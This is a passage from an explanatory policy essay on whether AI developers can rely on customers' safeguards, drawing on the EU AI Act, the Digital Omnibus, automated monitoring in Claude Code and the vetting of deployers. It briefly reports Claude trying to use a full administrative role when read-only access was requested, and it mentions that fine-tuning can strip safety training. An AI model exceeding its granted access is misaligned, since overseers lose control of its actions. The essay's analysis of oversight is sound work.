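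That company, the integrator, must then check whether the assumptions are true of its own design. Suppose the chip maker has assumed that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 50 milliseconds if it freezes. If the braking system has no such circuit, the integrator must add one, ask for a different chip, or show that the brakes are safe without the circuit.

An AI developer could write its expectations as assumptions that a customer can check. Anthropic's requirement to "meaningfully review" a refusal gives an insurer little to check. A more specific assumption would be that a trained adjuster spends at least ten minutes on each refusal and stops at least 30% of the wrong ones. If the insurer's adjusters had only two minutes for each refusal, both companies would know that the developer's safety estimate did not apply to that insurer.

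The approach has worked less well where the assumptions were vague, as in some of the exposure scenarios that European chemical suppliers send their customers. Assumptions about people also go out of date sooner than assumptions about circuits, because a soldered circuit usually stays in place, while an adjuster's workload can double in a month.

### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Anthropic is the provider of its Claude models, but a firm that builds hiring software on Claude is normally the provider of that software, and the employer that buys it is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring software, so they fall mostly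 on the model developer's customers and on the businesses that buy from those customers.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks in much the same order as a device maker. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the Act's text, the provider should first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have, and test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance.

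The employer's duties, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, resemble those in Anthropic's usage policy but go further. The employer must:

- use the software according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the software and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell candidates that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them
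- stop using the software, and alert the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk.

The Act lets employers decide how to organise the oversight, so an employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter and give her 200 rejections to review in an hour. A regulator might object that she lacks the "necessary support", but the Act does not set a minimum time per case.

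### Misuse that a provider should foresee

A provider can't assume that everyone will follow its instructions. It must also estimate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". ISO 14971 has a similar term, which van Vroonhoven says covers both mistakes and deliberate departures, including off-label use.

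Suppose the hiring firm's instructions tell recruiters to consider every rejection carefully, and one recruiter approves 200 in an hour. She isn't using the software as the firm intended, but after the experiments with Claude Code's testers and with doctors, it would be hard to call her behaviour unforeseeable. On this reading, the firm has to estimate what happens to candidates when recruiters barely review the rejections, even if the recruiter is at fault.

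Article 9 is less clear about what the firm must do with the results of its risk assessment. One part ties safety measures to the risks of intended use, while another calls for reducing all the assessed risks, including those from misuse. Either way, the firm must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. Van Vroonhoven concedes that device makers find it difficult to predict use errors and their probability.

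### Can a developer simply forbid high-risk uses?

Many general-purpose products could be used for a high-risk purpose that their makers never intended. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's policy forbids customers to screen job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a company does so anyway. That company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also says that a user who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's obligations.

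An amendment this July made such bans more attractive to suppliers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the original supplier must help the new provider comply by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But it doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy could thus excuse a developer from helping the customers who most need help. The ban might deter some of them, but it won't deter everyone, as the example of Copilot's imaginary recruiter illustrates.

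The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, would limit this tactic. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a provider can't keep its system out of the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) adds that the Commission is concerned with products whose overall presentation allows for or promotes such uses. For example, a company that advertises a chatbot to recruiters couldn't rely on terms that forbid using it for recruitment.

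### Which duties have to wait

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The table combines dates from the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
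|---|---|---|
| Give documentation to companies that build on a general-purpose model | Model's provider | August 2, 2025 |
| Make new chatbots disclose that they are AI | System's provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Prevent AI sexual images of real people without their consent | System's provider | December 2, 2026 |
| Manage risks, including foreseeable misuse, in areas such as hiring and education | System's provider | December 2, 2027 |
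| Assign competent oversight, monitor and keep logs in those areas | Deployer | December 2, 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Both | August 2, 2028 |

For another year, a developer can't count on the AI Act to make European employers appoint a competent reviewer. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff, which already applies. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

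### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give documentation to companies that build on their models, according to a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also has a safety and security chapter for the few developers whose models pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Wrongful insurance refusals are not that sort of risk, so the chapter offers little for most of the safeguards in a usage policy.

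The chapter doesn't settle how far a developer may count on its customers' measures against systemic risks. It applies to models, not to the systems that others build from them, but it expects developers to take account of the software a model will foreseeably be built into. Its examples of safety measures include giving other companies tools to reduce risk. It has no flat ban like the one in the 2012 device annex, but signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether measures work. On a fair reading, a developer that counts customers' content filters toward its own safety case should be able to show that customers switch the filters on and that the filters stop what they should.

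### Safer defaults and automated review

The most direct way to rely less on customers is to make the product safer when they do nothing. Claude Code's automated check works this way, and in October Anthropic announced that the same check would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

While the check is on, Claude Code also ignores the very broad permission rules that many users had written. Anthropic designed the check never to approve certain actions, including sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave this mode or run the command personally.

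Claude Code still goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That user may be a poor reviewer, though someone who rarely sees a prompt might read it more carefully. A company's administrator can also turn the check off. The check missed about one in nine dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

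A claims product could also have safer defaults. The software could pay straightforward claims automatically and leave the rest undecided and without a recommendation, so that the adjuster has to form a view before seeing the model's. This would take more of the insurer's time, and some insurers would try to switch it off. A second model could check refusals for common mistakes, such as an overlooked receipt, but it might make the same mistakes as the first if it had learned from similar data.

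### Vetting and verified access

A developer can also be more selective about its customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream developers run "know your customer" checks, like those banks perform, before letting a company modify a model. Even a few questions at sign-up would give the developer a list of insurers or toymakers to test later, although some customers might lie or go through a reseller.

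Verification is stronger because the customer has to produce evidence before getting access. For example, Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before selling AI toys for children. Similarly, according to a recital in the European Union's new Omnibus law, a company that offers a system for making intimate images of real people should have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the image. Ticking a box to accept a policy would probably not be enough.

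Whether a developer can count on its customers depends on what it verifies. For years the fentanyl programme checked that doctors were enrolled but not that patients were opioid-tolerant. Similarly, an AI developer that verified an adjuster's qualifications would learn nothing about the adjuster's workload. It would do better to offer automated refusals only to insurers that had recently passed a test with planted claims, and to require a new test each year.

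### Limits outside the model

Hard limits like the cap on a robot arm's force can work for software too. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the attempt, but if Claude's account had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even undetected.

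But such limits are usually part of the deployer's systems. An insurer's software could block a rejection letter until an adjuster had opened the file and entered a reason. The AI developer can recommend this feature or supply code for it, but the insurer or its software firm has to install it. Even then, the feature would guarantee only that someone had typed a reason. Such limits work best for preventing actions that are always wrong, such as exceeding a maximum dose. A fixed limit can't determine whether rejecting a claim is wrong, because that depends on the claim.

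EU law now leaves providers little room to rely on customers to prevent one kind of harm. Since December 2, a provider may not offer a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has adequate safeguards. These can include usage restrictions, but the safeguards together must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such images. Legislators apparently decided that the provider was better placed to prevent this harm, which makes sense because a deployer that wants the images won't install a filter against them.

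### The case for relying on customers

Deployers usually know their setting much better than the developer. Clinicians in San Francisco, for example, noticed that a scheduling tool was double-booking patients partly on the basis of ethnicity and income. A developer that wrote one rule for how every insurer reviews refused claims would probably require too much review for windscreens and too little for house fires. The Act's drafters seem to have had this in mind when they left deployers free to organise their own oversight.

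Central control also has drawbacks. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on upstream developers could encourage widespread surveillance, such as storing customers' chat logs for long periods. A hospital may have chosen a cloud reseller precisely because the AI developer can't see patient data there. Developers might also respond to stricter duties by forbidding all modifications, which would block useful products along with harmful ones and leave large developers with more power. The device makers and notified bodies similarly argued in 2014 that a duty to reduce risk without limit could make devices unaffordable for many patients.

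Automated protection can interfere with users' work too. At Gusto, a payroll company, the check has blocked an action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but doesn't report how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

These are good reasons to let deployers decide how to perform a check, but weaker reasons to assume that they perform it. The San Francisco clinicians found the problem because they checked, which many hospitals don't do.

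### Released weights

A developer that releases its model's weights can't suspend a customer or change a default. It can still build protections into the model before release, but others can remove them. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that further training can cheaply undo a model's safety training while largely preserving its abilities.

Built-in protection therefore does little against a deployer that wants to remove it, but it does help when a careless deployer runs the model unchanged and never adds the recommended filter. Careless deployers of this kind may be far more common.

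With a hosted model, a developer can rely on customers provisionally and tighten access if a test goes badly. It can't tighten access to weights it has already released, so it needs evidence about deployers' behaviour before release. It could get some by first offering the same model as a hosted service, although the customers who later download the weights may behave differently.

### Should the law regulate the companies in between?

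If the developer lacks control, a regulator could place duties directly on the companies that modify models. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and rules for upstream developers, then watch whether modified models cause harm. If they did, direct duties would apply to a company that had altered an already regulated model and met either of two conditions:

- it had knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way
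- it had other reasons to believe that its changes could have raised the risk to an unacceptable level, for example because the upstream developer had warned against them.

Such a company would have to register, describe its changes and intended use, and demonstrate that the risk was acceptable, for example by showing that the upstream developer's safety case still held.

The proposal would let a regulator act against the company that created the danger. It would also prevent a developer subject to strict rules from setting up a subsidiary to make the modifications it was not allowed to make itself. But regulators would have a fast-growing number of companies to police. More than 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did by the end of that year. Small firms might ignore the rules if they couldn't afford to comply or thought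 that nobody would check.

The proposal would not apply to an insurer that used an unmodified model and skipped the review. Only duties on deployers, like those in Article 26, would cover that insurer, and New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that such duties achieve little unless someone looks for violations.

### When reliance is credible

A developer can start by asking what would happen if no customer performed the safeguard. In the earlier example, the fifty insurers' models together recommend 100 wrong refusals a month. If the developer could accept all 100, it would not need to know anything about the adjusters.

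Suppose instead that the developer has decided to accept no more than 60 wrong refusals (an arbitrary limit). In the invented test, insurers stopped 34 of 100 planted errors, and the 95% confidence interval began at about 25%. A cautious developer would count on review to catch only 25% of mistakes, which would leave 75 wrong refusals. To meet its limit, it would have to reduce the model's mistakes from 100 to 80, because review could then be expected to let through 60 (80 × 0.75). If it didn't count on review at all, it would have to reduce them to 60. The evidence about adjusters would therefore halve the improvement the model needs, from 40 fewer mistakes to 20. Adjusters might catch a smaller share as mistakes became rarer, so the developer would have to repeat the test on the improved model.

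Counting on customers in this way is credible under the following conditions:

1. The people who perform the check have the information, skill and time to do it, and ordinary staff have shown this in a realistic trial.
2. The deployer has its own reason to perform the check, because it would lose money or because an inspector would probably notice.
3. Someone independent has recently measured how many errors the check stops at similar deployers, and the developer claims no more than the low end of that estimate.
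4. The developer would find out if the check lapsed, and could then restrict access or switch to another protection.
5. The developer could tolerate a complete failure of the check at any one deployer.

An insurer's search for claims it has overpaid probably meets most of these conditions already. Its review of refused claims doesn't, because the insurer gains from a wrong refusal and the developer can't see the review. The developer could supply the missing incentive by making the insurer's access to the model depend on how its reviewers handle planted claims. If it can't do that, it should assume that the review stops no wrong refusals and set its target for the model accordingly. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, one careless deployer might cause a disaster, so even a very high compliance rate would not justify leaving the protection to customers.
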